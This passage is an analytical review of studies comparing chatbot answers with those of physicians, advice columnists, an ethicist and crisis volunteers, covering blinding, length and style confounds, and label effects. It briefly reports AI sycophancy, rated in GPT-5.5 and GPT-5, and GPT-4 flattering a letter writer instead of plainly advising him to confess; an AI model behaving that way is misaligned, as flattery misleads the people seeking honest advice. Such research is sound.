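The 4.2 depends on only three votes for the chatbot, so these figures are approximate. Still, unblinding is very unlikely to have reversed the result. Even with a bias of 3, meaning that raters would choose the physician 19 times out of 20 when the answers were equally good, the physicians would have stayed well ahead. By comparison, when Ruben and colleagues varied the stated author of the Reddit replies, it affected lay readers' empathy ratings only about a third as much as the actual author did.

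By the same arithmetic, a bias of 1 lowers the chatbot's result in Hannover by less than three points, but it would turn a tie into a 73% win for the physicians. So unblinding matters little when a study's result is lopsided, unless the bias is enormous, but it can invalidate a finding of modest preference.

Raters may also recognize an AI answer because its content is poor, in which case the ratings would need no correction for recognition. A clinical pharmacologist who reads that Actrapid is a painkiller can tell both that the answer is bad and that a chatbot probably wrote it. Drug trials have a similar problem, because patients who feel better often guess correctly that they received the real drug.

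Researchers can separate the two possibilities by asking raters how they recognized the source, or by editing both answers to the same length and layout and checking whether raters recognize the source less often. They can also attach false labels, as Ruben and colleagues did. The Hannover researchers did not examine how raters recognized the chatbot, so nobody knows how often it was by an error and how often it was by one answer being more than twice as long as the other.

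### A handbook and an inbox

*Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* also has a strong human baseline. Its human answers came from a Chinese handbook on inflammatory bowel disease, then in its ninth printing, written mainly by eight specialists with contributions from 55 other practitioners. For 263 questions, three doctors and three patients compared the handbook's answers with those GPT-3.5 gave in September 2023. The researchers helped the chatbot by adding up to three clarifying prompts when it misunderstood a term.

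ChatGPT won 48.4% of the 1,578 votes, with a margin of error from 45.9 to 50.9%. Average scores for overall quality were almost identical, at 3.98 for ChatGPT and 3.95 for the handbook. The only clear difference was in completeness, where ChatGPT scored 4.21 and the handbook 3.88.

The unanimous votes suggest that the raters could tell the answers apart, even though the overall result was close to 50%. If six raters had voted independently at these overall rates, they would have unanimously chosen ChatGPT for about three questions and the handbook for about five. They actually did so for 12 and 17. Some of ChatGPT's answers were recognizably better and others were recognizably worse, and these roughly canceled out.

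ChatGPT did significantly worse on a series of 20 questions that experienced patients had helped the doctors to answer. The patients' contributions to the book mainly concerned psychological issues, where one might expect a warm-sounding chatbot to do best. People who have lived with a disease for years may be a better baseline for some questions than specialists.

The study's results on empathy are inconsistent. The researchers describe ChatGPT as inferior overall, yet they report a higher average for it, 4.06 against 3.99 for the doctors. They also report that three patients favored the doctors and three physicians saw no difference, which could not produce a lead for ChatGPT. Either the averages or the wording must have been reversed.

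GPT-3.5 won about 79% of the votes against volunteers on a forum, 48% against a specialist handbook, and 1% against a hospital's drug information service. The questions, raters and languages also differed, so the variation can't be attributed entirely to the human baseline. But all three results came from the same model generation within about nine months, and any one of them would have been a poor predictor of the other two.

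Physicians' ordinary messages to their own patients are a weaker baseline. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, compared AI replies to 59 messages from electronic health records at Stanford with the replies clinicians had sent. Thirty people from a research registry rated their satisfaction with the replies from 1 to 5. The AI's replies averaged 3.96 and the clinicians' 3.05, with a similar lead in cardiology, endocrinology and internal medicine.

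The clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters and the AI's 1,471. In internal medicine the clinicians averaged only 146, which leaves little room for an explanation or a kind word. Satisfaction rose with length for the clinicians' replies but not for the AI's. This is consistent with raters penalizing extreme brevity more than they rewarded length itself.

The way the researchers chose the replies also favored the AI. They generated answers with two chatbots, with and without an engineered prompt, and had clinicians score them. Of these, they showed the 30 participants only the best-scoring version, which came from Stanford's own GPT system. They did not select or improve the clinicians' replies in the same way. Kim and colleagues report hiding the source of the replies from the clinicians who scored quality and empathy, but do not mention hiding it from the participants who rated satisfaction.

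These participants were also third-party raters. A patient who has seen the same cardiologist for six years may be quite happy with "Looks fine, see you in March," even though a stranger sees only that it is short.

Experts who know they are in a study may do little better than those on a public forum if they write quickly. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, Vedder, Blank and colleagues (2025) collected 200 real questions about weight-loss surgery in Germany and had two specialists and GPT-4o answer them. In a blinded survey, 189 patients each rated the answers to ten questions. Of the patients, 64.9% preferred GPT-4o's answers, 18.5% preferred the specialists', and the rest rated them equally.

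The specialists spent 219 minutes on all 200 questions, a little over a minute on each. Their answers averaged about 230 characters and GPT-4o's about 580, weighted by the number of easy, medium and hard questions. Patients thought the specialists' answers were somewhat too short and GPT-4o's slightly too long. They scored the two almost equally for clarity, 4.6 to 4.8, but scored GPT-4o 1.1 points higher on completeness and 0.9 higher on empathy. On harder questions, the specialists wrote more and their completeness and empathy scores rose, while GPT-4o's scores did not change significantly.

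Whether the expert is a specialist can matter, as well as the time spent. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* summarizes a study by Singhal and colleagues in which raters preferred an AI's medical answers to those of generalist physicians but not to those of specialists. It also describes a comparison on sleep problems in which laypeople found ChatGPT more empathetic and more helpful than sleep specialists. Professionals agreed that ChatGPT was more empathetic but found the specialists more helpful.

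### What the pooled results add

Two reviews have combined results from studies like these, but only for empathy. Both report the AI's lead in standard deviations, as Cohen's d does.

| | Howcroft and colleagues | Richter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies reviewed | 15 | 10 |
| Studies pooled | 13 | 4 |
| Pooled gap in AI's favor | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| Margin of error | 0.54 to 1.20 | 0.44 to 1.60 |
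| Risk of bias | Moderate in 9 studies, serious in 6 | No formal rating |

If AI and human scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a gap of 0.87 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen AI reply would outscore a randomly chosen human one about 73% of the time. With a gap of 1.02, the figure is 76%. These are large effects, but many human replies would still outscore AI replies.

The second review does not independently confirm the first, because three of the four studies that Richter and colleagues pooled also appear in the earlier review. For the fourth, the bowel disease study, they report the overall quality scores, 3.98 and 3.95, as empathy scores. Correcting this would probably change little, since the actual empathy scores were also close together, but the error reduces confidence in an average of four numbers.

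The studies behind these averages also disagree with one another. Richter and colleagues estimated that 73% of the variation between their four results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Without the bowel disease study, the pooled gap would have been about 1.25. In the review by Howcroft and colleagues, both studies that favored humans were about dermatology. It is unclear whether skin questions differ from other medical questions or those dermatologists wrote good replies.

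The method of measurement may matter even more. Only one study in the earlier review used a validated questionnaire. On its scale of 10 to 50, people with multiple sclerosis rated GPT-3.5 just 1.38 points above neurologists. This gap, about 3% of the range, is hard to reconcile with the near-tenfold difference in empathetic replies on Reddit. A validated scale may be less affected by a sympathetic opening line, or the neurologists may have been a better baseline than the Reddit volunteers.

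Evaluators do not always prefer the answers they rate most empathetic, either. In a Chinese study of questions about autism, which both reviews include, ChatGPT scored highest for empathy. But evaluators preferred the physicians' answers 46.9% of the time, ChatGPT's 34.9%, and a Chinese chatbot's the rest of the time. They found the physicians' advice more useful. A pooled empathy score is therefore a poor substitute for a pooled preference rate.

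### From single answers to consultations

Doctors in a clinic ask questions before giving advice, but none of these tests allowed that. Google built its research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) for that kind of exchange. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu et al., 2025), trained actors played patients in 159 scenarios and consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary care physicians by text chat. The actors did not know which was which, and neither did the specialist physicians who later judged the consultations. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors did so on 25 of 26.

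The scenarios had known diagnoses, so the researchers could also check accuracy without relying on raters' preferences. AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians'. When AMIE worked from transcripts of the physicians' conversations instead of its own, it diagnosed about equally well, so its advantage seems to have come more from interpreting what patients said than from asking better questions or putting them at ease. These results are much better evidence for the content explanation than a preference rate alone.

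The physicians were still at a disadvantage, because they rarely conduct a whole consultation by typing and could not examine, see or hear the patient. The patients were actors with scripts, who are more orderly than worried patients, who may leave an important symptom such as chest pain until last. The result shows that AMIE beat primary care physicians at text consultations, the form of medicine that suits a language model best.

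Researchers tested later versions of AMIE on harder tasks. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*, Saab and colleagues (2025) added skin photographs, electrocardiograms and documents to 105 scenarios, and specialists again rated AMIE above primary care physicians on most measures, including diagnostic accuracy. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, Palepu and colleagues (2025) used 100 scenarios that each spanned several visits. Specialists judged AMIE's management decisions to be at least as good as the physicians' overall, and rated its choices of treatments and tests as more precise.

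*AI Recommendations Versus Physician Decisions* (2025), by Dan Zeltzer of Tel Aviv University and colleagues, studied real patients in urgent care video visits for respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye and dental symptoms. An AI system prepared recommendations before each visit, and the physician made the final decision. HealthDay (2025) reported that the AI's recommendations were more often rated higher for quality. The study's design makes this result harder to interpret. The physicians had access to the AI's recommendations but may or may not have read them. The system also gave no recommendation when its confidence was low, so the physicians handled some of the most uncertain cases without it.

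A randomized study from October 2026 tested advice to doctors, the same kind of task as in Hannover. According to the news report *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They also adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed it came from. The AI only tied with the specialists, but that is far better than three votes out of 210.

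If doctors' beliefs about the source really made so little difference, unblinding may be a smaller problem when doctors are the raters than the earlier experiments on laypeople suggest. Adopting a recommendation is also a more serious decision than preferring it, though doctors can adopt bad advice too.

### Do the old failures persist?

The Hannover result is a poor guide to newer models. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on the Danish drug queries, although the raters there were not blinded. In a German study that Richter and colleagues review, physicians scored GPT-4's answers to 100 patient questions at 4.51 out of 5 for correctness and an expert panel's at 3.55. Palepu and colleagues tested knowledge of medicines with multiple-choice questions drawn from national drug references, and AMIE outperformed primary care physicians on the harder ones. Although a multiple-choice test is easier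 than an open question about a patient on nine drugs, a system that made basic errors, such as classifying insulin as a painkiller, would do poorly on it.

The Hannover researchers had also suggested that the lack of a medical focus hurt ChatGPT's performance. That explanation now looks weak. The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which general models such as Claude and Gemini did better than dedicated medical tools.

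The best direct test would be to put the 70 Hannover queries to a current model, edit both sets of answers to the same length, and have pharmacologists with no connection to the centre rate them. Without such a test, the evidence suggests that gross factual errors have become much rarer, while errors of omission and emphasis remain. In the study of weight-loss surgery, an independent specialist who did not know which answers came from the model found that 13 of GPT-4o's 200 answers needed correction, compared with 9 of the human specialists' answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

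One of GPT-4o's 13 answers was potentially dangerous because it left out critical information. Another told a patient that a gastric band was an alternative to a bypass or a sleeve operation. It correctly listed the band's drawbacks but did not mention that surgeons now rarely use it because of its complications and poorer results. A patient could not have known from the answer that anything was missing.

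## Newspaper advice columnists and a professional ethicist

Comparisons of personal advice depend even more on raters' opinions than comparisons of medical answers do. A specialist can check a medical answer for errors, but there is no such check for advice on whether a man should tell his spouse about his secret trust fund. The advice comparisons look fairer than the Reddit study in one respect, because newspaper columnists answer strangers' questions for a living and so should be a stronger human baseline than doctors volunteering in their spare time.

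For *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (2023), Howe, Fay and colleagues randomly chose five questions from each of ten well-known columns, including Dear Abby, Miss Manners, Ask a Manager and The Ethicist. The 50 questions dated from November 2019 to June 2023. In June 2023, the researchers gave each question to GPT-4 in a fresh session and kept its first answer. They did not tell GPT-4 to be empathetic.

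The study recruited about 400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read one question with both answers, unsigned, and judged which answer was more balanced, complete, empathetic, and helpful, and which was better. Raters favored GPT-4's answers on all five. But those answers averaged 281 words and the columnists' 142, so, as in the Reddit study, raters may have preferred the AI's answers because they were longer.

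Howe and colleagues therefore ran another survey of about 400 people, this time telling GPT-4 to answer each question in fewer words than the columnist had used. Its answers averaged 143 words, and participants again preferred them on all five measures.

The paper charts the size of these wins without listing the percentages. For the equal-length survey, though, they follow from the published test statistics. With 400 choices between two answers, a preference rate p produces

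t = (p − 0.5) / √(p(1 − p) / 399)

and solving for p gives these approximate figures:

| Which answer was... | Participants who chose GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| More complete | 77% |
| More balanced | 75% |
| More helpful | 74% |
| Better | 73% |
| More empathetic | 69% |

The formula also gives 84.5% for another question in the survey, where the paper reports 85%, so the reconstruction is probably sound. The first survey's analysis was more complicated, so the formula gives only a minimum for it, about 77% for the better answer. Halving GPT-4's word count therefore seems to have lowered its percentage by at least four points, though probably not by many more.

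The blinding also worked, so participants' opinions of AI do not explain why they preferred GPT-4's answers. At the end of each survey, Howe and colleagues revealed that a computer had written one of the two answers and asked which one. Participants were right 54% of the time in the first survey and 49% in the equal-length one, neither significantly different from guessing. Each participant saw only one pair of answers, so nobody could learn to recognize GPT-4's style. In the Hannover study, by contrast, raters recognized nearly every chatbot answer.

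Howe and colleagues also asked participants who they would want to answer a social dilemma of their own, and 77% in the first survey and 85% in the equal-length survey chose a human.

### What equal length leaves open

The equal-length survey rules out the simplest style explanation, that raters prefer answers just for being longer. It is better evidence on this point than the reanalysis of long Reddit replies because the researchers changed the length themselves.

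Length was the only part of style that Howe and colleagues controlled, and it is the easiest to measure. The lengths matched on average, but GPT-4's answer was rarely exactly as long as the columnist's. More importantly, two answers of 142 words can still differ in warmth, layout, and gentleness toward the letter writer.

The columnists also wrote to entertain, because most people who read an advice column do not have the problem in the letter. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* describes Ask Ann Landers as having entertained readers for half a century. A columnist may keep people reading with a joke, an anecdote or a scolding, which leaves fewer words for advice. This may be why participants found GPT-4's answers more complete even at equal length.

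The columnists were skilled writers but a doubtful human baseline, because their job was somewhat different from the one the raters were judging. Howe and colleagues chose them because, unlike the physicians on Reddit, they were trying to be empathetic. That is true of some columnists more than others, and one who amuses readers at the letter writer's expense isn't trying to sympathize. A fairer test would pay the same columnists to write privately to the person who asked.

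GPT-4's training data may also have included some of the columns. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the vast majority of that data dates from before September 2021. About half of the period that Howe and colleagues sampled falls before that date. A model trained on a columnist's answer could reuse its best points and add others. The resulting answer would be better, but it would not show that the model could have produced the columnist's points on its own.

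### Students instead of ethicists

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), which people cite as evidence of AI's moral expertise, compared GPT-4 with undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course, not with professional ethicists. The students explained in a few sentences why each of ten acts, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or was not wrong. Two trained raters picked the best answers from 68 students.

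A sample of 286 adults, representative of the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, then compared the answers without knowing that any came from an AI. On average, they agreed with GPT-4 in about two more of the ten pairs than they did with the student, and rated GPT-4 more intelligent in about three more pairs than the student. They also rated GPT-4 more trustworthy, fair and rational, but not more compassionate.

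The excerpts suggest why. The student wrote that the robber had taken a hard-working person's money to feed an addiction. GPT-4 wrote that the robbery violated the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". Both condemn the act for much the same reason, but GPT-4 used the vocabulary of an ethics textbook. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a 2025 reply to the study, attributes GPT-4's advantage to style, as its title indicates. GPT-4's answers were also about a quarter longer than the students'.

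Only seven participants guessed unprompted that an AI was involved. But after the researchers revealed this, 80% of participants correctly identified GPT-4's answer more than half the time. They had seen ten pairs of answers, compared with one in the advice column surveys, and first-time philosophy students had written the human answers.

### GPT-4o against The Ethicist

Kwame Anthony Appiah is a much stronger opponent. He is a professor of philosophy and law at New York University and writes The Ethicist, a weekly column in the *New York Times*. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared his advice with that of GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024.

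Nine hundred people in the United States rated the advice on 50 dilemmas from the column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the results were as follows:

| Rated quality | Result |
|---|---|
| Morally correct | GPT-4o higher |
| Trustworthy | GPT-4o higher |
| Thoughtful | GPT-4o higher |
| Accurate | GPT-4o higher |
| Nuanced | No significant difference |

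Maximilian Maier, who studies bias in language models' moral decisions, told PsyPost that people had rated the AI's advice only "slightly" higher, and that the higher ratings did not make the advice sounder. With 900 raters, even a slight lead can be statistically significant.

The Decoder also reports that GPT-4o's advice used more moral and more positive language than Appiah's, which may explain part of its lead but not all of it. It adds that participants could often identify AI-generated text when asked. If they had suspected that GPT-4o wrote the advice while they were rating it, the AI label effect would probably have lowered its scores.

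Some of these columns could have been in GPT-4o's training data. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) says the data ran to October 2023 and included web crawls and paywalled material supplied by partners. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that this period at least partly overlaps with the columns in the study. The overlap weakens the claim that the model reasoned its way to advice as good as Appiah's, though it does not prove that the model was trained on his answers to these dilemmas or had memorized them. The origin of the advice matters less to someone who only wants it to be useful.

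### Teaching GPT-4 to write like Appiah

Meincke and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, set out to avoid both problems. They used 20 dilemmas that The Ethicist had published between May and August 2023 and a March 2023 version of GPT-4, so Appiah's answers could not have been in the model's training data. But Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that many of Appiah's earlier columns were.

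To reduce differences in style, the researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example. Their earlier working paper, *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023), includes the full instructions, which told GPT-4 to act as an ethicist answering readers' questions, write in the first person, and produce three or four long paragraphs. The researchers revised these instructions repeatedly until the format matched, without judging the quality of the advice. GPT-4's answers averaged 323 words and Appiah's 343.

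In the one answer that the working paper prints in full, GPT-4 imitated the format better than the substance. The letter came from a 44-year-old man who received $25,000 a month from a trust fund and had told his spouse, a doctor, that he was a consultant. GPT-4 wrote the right number of paragraphs in the first person, but filled them with phrases such as "a chasm of mistrust". It congratulated the man on his growing honesty and called the conversation "inevitable", but never told him outright to confess.

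GPT-4's most specific argument was that the doctor might have chosen to work less hard if they had known there was a safety net. But the man had already written that he often assured his spouse, the doctor, that there was no need to work, and that the doctor continued out of love for the job. GPT-4 could have argued that a trust fund is safer than a consultant's income, but it did not. The Appiah reply used as the model was more demanding. It concerned a mother who planned to disinherit children who married outside the Jewish faith, and Appiah consulted a scholar of Judaism before writing that her plan went further than religious law did.

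One answer out of 20 cannot show which writer was better overall, and the raters saw no overall difference. The pilot study, in September and October 2023, had three groups of raters: 100 people from Prolific (a site that recruits paid research participants), 69 Wharton business students, and 18 experts, of whom 17 responded. The experts were 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi, and each received a $250 gift card.

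Some raters saw one answer at a time and scored its usefulness from 1 to 7. GPT-4's answers averaged 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, not a significant difference. The margin of error ran from 0.26 points in Appiah's favor to 0.48 in GPT-4's, so the study can rule out a large gap but not a small one in either direction. Both sources did well with the expert raters, whose average score was just under 5 and who gave 37% of the answers a 6 or a 7.

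Other raters saw both answers and chose the more useful one:

| Raters | Choices | Chose GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific participants | 517 | 59.6% |
| Business students | 263 | 51.3% |
| Experts | 110 | 55.5% |
| All | 890 | 57% |

When Meincke and colleagues analyzed the groups separately, only the Prolific participants showed a significant preference. The 11 experts mildly favored GPT-4, but their margin of error, converted into percentages, runs from 34 to 75%, which is consistent with a clear preference for either side. Their choices are therefore good evidence that GPT-4's advice was not obviously worse than a professional's, but very weak evidence that it was better. For all raters together, the range was 50 to 64%.

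Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, told Scientific American that crowd workers might reject a carefully considered answer after a casual reading, which would be a problem for any claim that lay ratings establish moral expertise. The timings in the working paper give his objection some support. A dilemma and its two answers came to about 850 words. The typical Prolific participant spent 29 minutes on about ten of these sets, and the typical expert spent 39. That is enough time to read each set once at an ordinary pace or a little faster, but not to reconsider.

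By the end, most of the experts and students had worked out that the study involved AI, but they said they could not tell which answers it had written. Meincke and colleagues did not check this with a formal guessing test. If the participants were right, the style instructions made the AI's answers hard to tell from the human ones.

Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, that Appiah attributes the result to the AI being persuasive and having found a "cultural average". This is plausible, since RLHF rewards answers that a broad range of people like. An ethicist who takes a firm position on a disputed question will lose the votes of readers who disagree, while an answer close to average opinion will offend few readers.

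### Naming the source

The pilot hid the source of the advice, but people who consult a chatbot know that its advice comes from an AI. Meincke and colleagues therefore ran a larger experiment in 2025, with 642 Prolific participants, the same 20 dilemmas and GPT-4's advice. They randomly assigned participants to three conditions, and each participant considered five dilemmas.

| What participants saw | Chose the AI |
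|---|---|
| The dilemma, without any advice | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources named | 46.8% |
| Both answers, with their sources hidden | 53.7% |

Naming the source lowered the AI's result by 6.9 percentage points. This directly measures the AI label effect, because the two groups saw the same advice and answered the same question. In Meincke and colleagues' statistical model, the effect is 0.32 on the scale of the Bradley–Terry gap. The earlier calculation for the Hannover study assumed biases of 1, 2 and 3, so this evidence suggests those figures were high. However, the people in this experiment had no ties to either side, unlike the Hannover raters.

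The effect was small, but preferences were close enough that it changed which advice participants preferred overall. The usefulness scores also reversed. Participants rated Appiah's advice 0.28 points higher on the seven-point scale when the sources were named and 0.11 points lower when they were hidden, though the second difference was not significant.

The much larger jump, from 27.4 to 46.8%, is harder to interpret. Meincke and colleagues had expected people to become more accepting of AI advice after reading some, and this may well have happened. But the question also changed. People who saw only the dilemma said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT, while the others said which of two pieces of advice was more useful to the reader. Someone can find the chatbot's advice more useful and still want to hear from a person. Meincke and colleagues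 acknowledge that the change of wording could explain part of the jump. A programming error also left out most of the planned attention checks, which probably added noise to all three results.

The same distinction helps explain why people in the advice column surveys preferred GPT-4's answers but wanted a human to handle their own questions. They never learned which answer was the computer's, so they had no reason to change their general opinion of AI. Howe and colleagues suggest that people might have been more willing to consult ChatGPT if they had known it wrote the answer they liked. The Wharton experiment does not quite test this, because participants who read the labeled answers were not asked whom they would want to consult.

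A person can also reasonably prefer one writer's text but want another writer's attention. Someone facing a painful decision may want advice from a person who has lived through one, or who can be held responsible for the advice.

Studies that only ask people to guess the source are less informative about the label effect. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) found that people agreed less with moral judgments they believed an AI had written, whoever had written them. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias, but participants formed the beliefs themselves, so, as in Hannover, a poor answer may have prompted the guess that an AI wrote it. The AI answers came from two models in the GPT-3.5 family, already several years old.

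A newer experiment found a large preference for AI even though the researchers truthfully told participants whether they were talking to an AI or a person. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision in a live chat with GPT-5.5 and others with another participant. They rated GPT-5.5 about 0.9 standard deviations higher than human partners for trustworthiness and for the quality of its advice, though they also found it more sycophantic.

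The label effect may still exist. The human advisers were other paid participants with no special knowledge, and they wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, while GPT-5.5 wrote 525. A bias of the size measured at Wharton would be hard to detect alongside such a large difference. About a third of the people who talked to a human did not believe they were talking to one, although the main results held when Maier and colleagues excluded them.

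GPT-5.5 was the more persuasive adviser, but it did not significantly change how much people donated. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to GPT-5.5, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without any advice. GPT-5.5's advice was also different in conversation. When researchers asked it how to split the money outside a conversation, it recommended giving the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The comparisons with Appiah and the other columnists all used single answers, so they may not show what advice a person would get after several rounds of explaining what they wanted to do.

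### Whether matching the style shrank the lead

GPT-4o beat Appiah on four of five qualities, while GPT-4 roughly tied with him after the researchers made it write like him. Style may have accounted for most of the difference.

| | Dillion and colleagues | Meincke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
| Dilemmas | 50 | 20 |
| Raters | 900 US adults | Prolific participants, business students and experts |
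| Style | AI's wording more moral and more positive | AI imitated Appiah's style and length |
| Could the AI have read Appiah's answers? | Yes, some of them | No |
| Blinded result | AI higher on four qualities, level on nuance | AI level on usefulness, chosen 57% and 53.7% of the time |

The studies differ in nearly every row, and any of these differences could have produced the gap. GPT-4o was a newer model and may have given better advice. It may also have drawn on Appiah's published answers. The studies also used different raters, who judged whether advice was "morally correct" in one study and "useful" in the other.

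There may be little gap to explain. If Maier is right that GPT-4o's lead was slight, it could be close to GPT-4's lead in the Wharton studies, where the margins of error allow for a small advantage. A slight lead can be statistically significant in a study of 900 people but not in one of 187, so calling the first result a win and the second a tie exaggerates the difference between them.

The best sign in these studies that matching style shrinks the AI's advantage comes from comparing the advice column surveys with the work at Wharton. Raters chose GPT-4's answers about 73% of the time in the advice column surveys, where only their length matched the columnists', and 54 to 57% of the time at Wharton, where GPT-4 also imitated Appiah's format and voice. On the log-odds scale, the advantage was about 1.0 in the surveys and between 0.15 and 0.3 at Wharton. Both teams used GPT-4 from the first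 half of 2023.

But the human baseline changed as well. Only five of the 50 questions in the surveys came from The Ethicist. Appiah, a philosopher, writes more than 300 words per answer, while the columnists in the surveys averaged 142. His answers may have been harder to beat. The instructions to write long first-person paragraphs in someone else's style could also have made GPT-4's advice less practical.

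The choice of dilemmas also matters a lot. The statistical model for the Wharton experiment includes an estimate of how much the AI's share of the choices varied between dilemmas. With the sources hidden, the AI would have received about 39% of the choices on a dilemma one standard deviation below the average and 69% on one the same distance above. A different set of 20 columns could easily have produced a narrow majority for Appiah.

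Meincke and colleagues noticed a pattern in four dilemmas where people who had read both labeled answers were less inclined to choose the AI than people who had read neither. One was about moving other people's unattended belongings on a beach, and another was about paying to enter a historical site linked to the Confederacy. These dilemmas were less emotional than most of the others, which dealt with matters such as infidelity. Appiah had told the readers clearly what to do, while the AI had been more abstract. This difference in content suggests that readers can prefer a firm answer when they mainly want a ruling. The researchers found the pattern after the fact, so it needs a separate test.

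To isolate the effect of style, researchers would have to have one model answer the same dilemmas with and without the instructions to imitate Appiah, then compare both sets of answers with his. An editor could also rewrite Appiah's answers in the chatbot's style.

*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a similar study with a weaker human baseline. It compared advice from GPT-4o and GPT-5 with the highest-voted comments on 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum about self-discipline. The raters were teachers, counselors, fitness coaches and others with experience giving advice, and they did not know the sources. They ranked both models above the most popular human comment, by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. They were more likely to identify the AI answers as AI than the human ones, but still preferred them. The result also held for posts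 written after GPT-4o's training data ended.

GPT-4o did better than the more advanced GPT-5 on every quality except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better. Newer models therefore don't necessarily outperform human experts by a wider margin, and a replication of the Ethicist studies with current models could favor either the AI or the Ethicist.

Kumar and colleagues then had an AI revise the human comments, with instructions to find gaps and make minimal changes. The revised human comments ranked first overall, ahead of GPT-4o's own advice even after the same kind of revision, though GPT-4o's revised advice still ranked first for long-term benefit. So the people on Reddit had useful things to say, and editing could fix much of their disadvantage. But filling gaps also adds advice, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from style.

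## Emotional support from crisis responders and therapists

Warmth is hard to dismiss as a style confound when people write for emotional support, because it is a large part of what they want. Someone who writes that their father died before they could say how much they cared probably wants, first of all, a sign that the reader understands, whereas people who write to an advice columnist usually want to know what to do.

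*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and methods filed in advance. The researchers wrote ten short first-person accounts, five of happy experiences and five of painful ones. The 556 participants, from the United States and Canada, read all ten accounts (six in the last experiment), each with one reply from a person and one from a January 2024 version of GPT-4. They rated the compassion of each reply from 1 to 5, then chose the one that addressed the account better.

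The human writers in the first two experiments were laypeople. Ten people recruited through Prolific answered all ten accounts, seven graduate students and research assistants ranked the writers, and the researchers kept the replies of the best five. In the last two experiments, the writers were five volunteers from the Distress Centres of Greater Toronto, which train people to take crisis calls. The researchers used the replies of all five volunteers and all five replies that GPT-4 generated for each account.

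| Experiment | Human writers | Sources | Participants | GPT-4's lead on compassion | GPT-4's preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected laypeople | Hidden | 54 | 0.58 | about 65% |
| 2 | Selected laypeople | Hidden | 98 | 0.65 | 68% |
| 2 | Selected laypeople | Named | 99 | 0.27 | 57% |
| 3 | Crisis responders | Hidden | 126 | 0.83 | 74% |
| 3 | Crisis responders | Named | 121 | 0.38 | 62% |
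| 4 | Crisis responders | Named | 58 | 0.50 | about 68% |

The paper gives no preference rates for the first and fourth experiments. The table's rates for those two are estimates based on the published effect sizes, assuming that participants differed from one another about as much as in the other experiments.

GPT-4 won every comparison, even when participants knew which reply it had written. But naming the sources reduced the preference for GPT-4 by 11 or 12 percentage points and its lead on compassion by more than half. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the preference fell by about 0.5 in both experiments, compared with 0.32 for the ethical advice that Meincke and colleagues tested. People may mind an AI author more when the message expresses sympathy, though the two teams used different raters and questions.

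### Phone volunteers writing to imaginary people

The third experiment is the most important of the four because its human writers were trained in the skill that participants were judging. The training seems to have helped them little. GPT-4's lead over the crisis responders was, if anything, larger than its lead over the laypeople. When Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared the two human groups directly, raters found the laypeople no less compassionate and did not prefer either group's replies.

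Part of the reason may be that the researchers had picked the laypeople for the quality of their replies, while the crisis responders were the five who volunteered. Ovsyannikova and colleagues also point to the time pressure and compassion fatigue that crisis responders report. Those may affect responders during their shifts, but these five were replying to a researcher's written accounts rather than taking live calls.

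A more likely problem is that the task left out most of what the crisis responders had trained for. On a call, a responder can hear that someone is crying, ask whether they are safe, and stay on the line until they are calmer. None of this is possible in a single written reply to a fictional person. The responders' expertise is in telephone support, so they are a doubtful expert baseline for written messages.

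In the third experiment, GPT-4's lead was larger on the painful accounts (0.71 points) than on the happy ones (0.51). The result therefore does not depend on the happy accounts, which might have put crisis responders at a disadvantage because people rarely call a crisis line with good news.

To help explain GPT-4's lead, readers in the fourth experiment rated how understanding, validating and caring each reply was. GPT-4 scored higher on all three, with the widest gap on caring, 3.24 to 2.69. These scores accounted for part of its advantage in compassion. This is a limited explanation, because a reader who has just rated a reply as compassionate is unlikely to rate it as uncaring, and the scores do not show which sentences made the difference.

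### Therapists who knew they were competing

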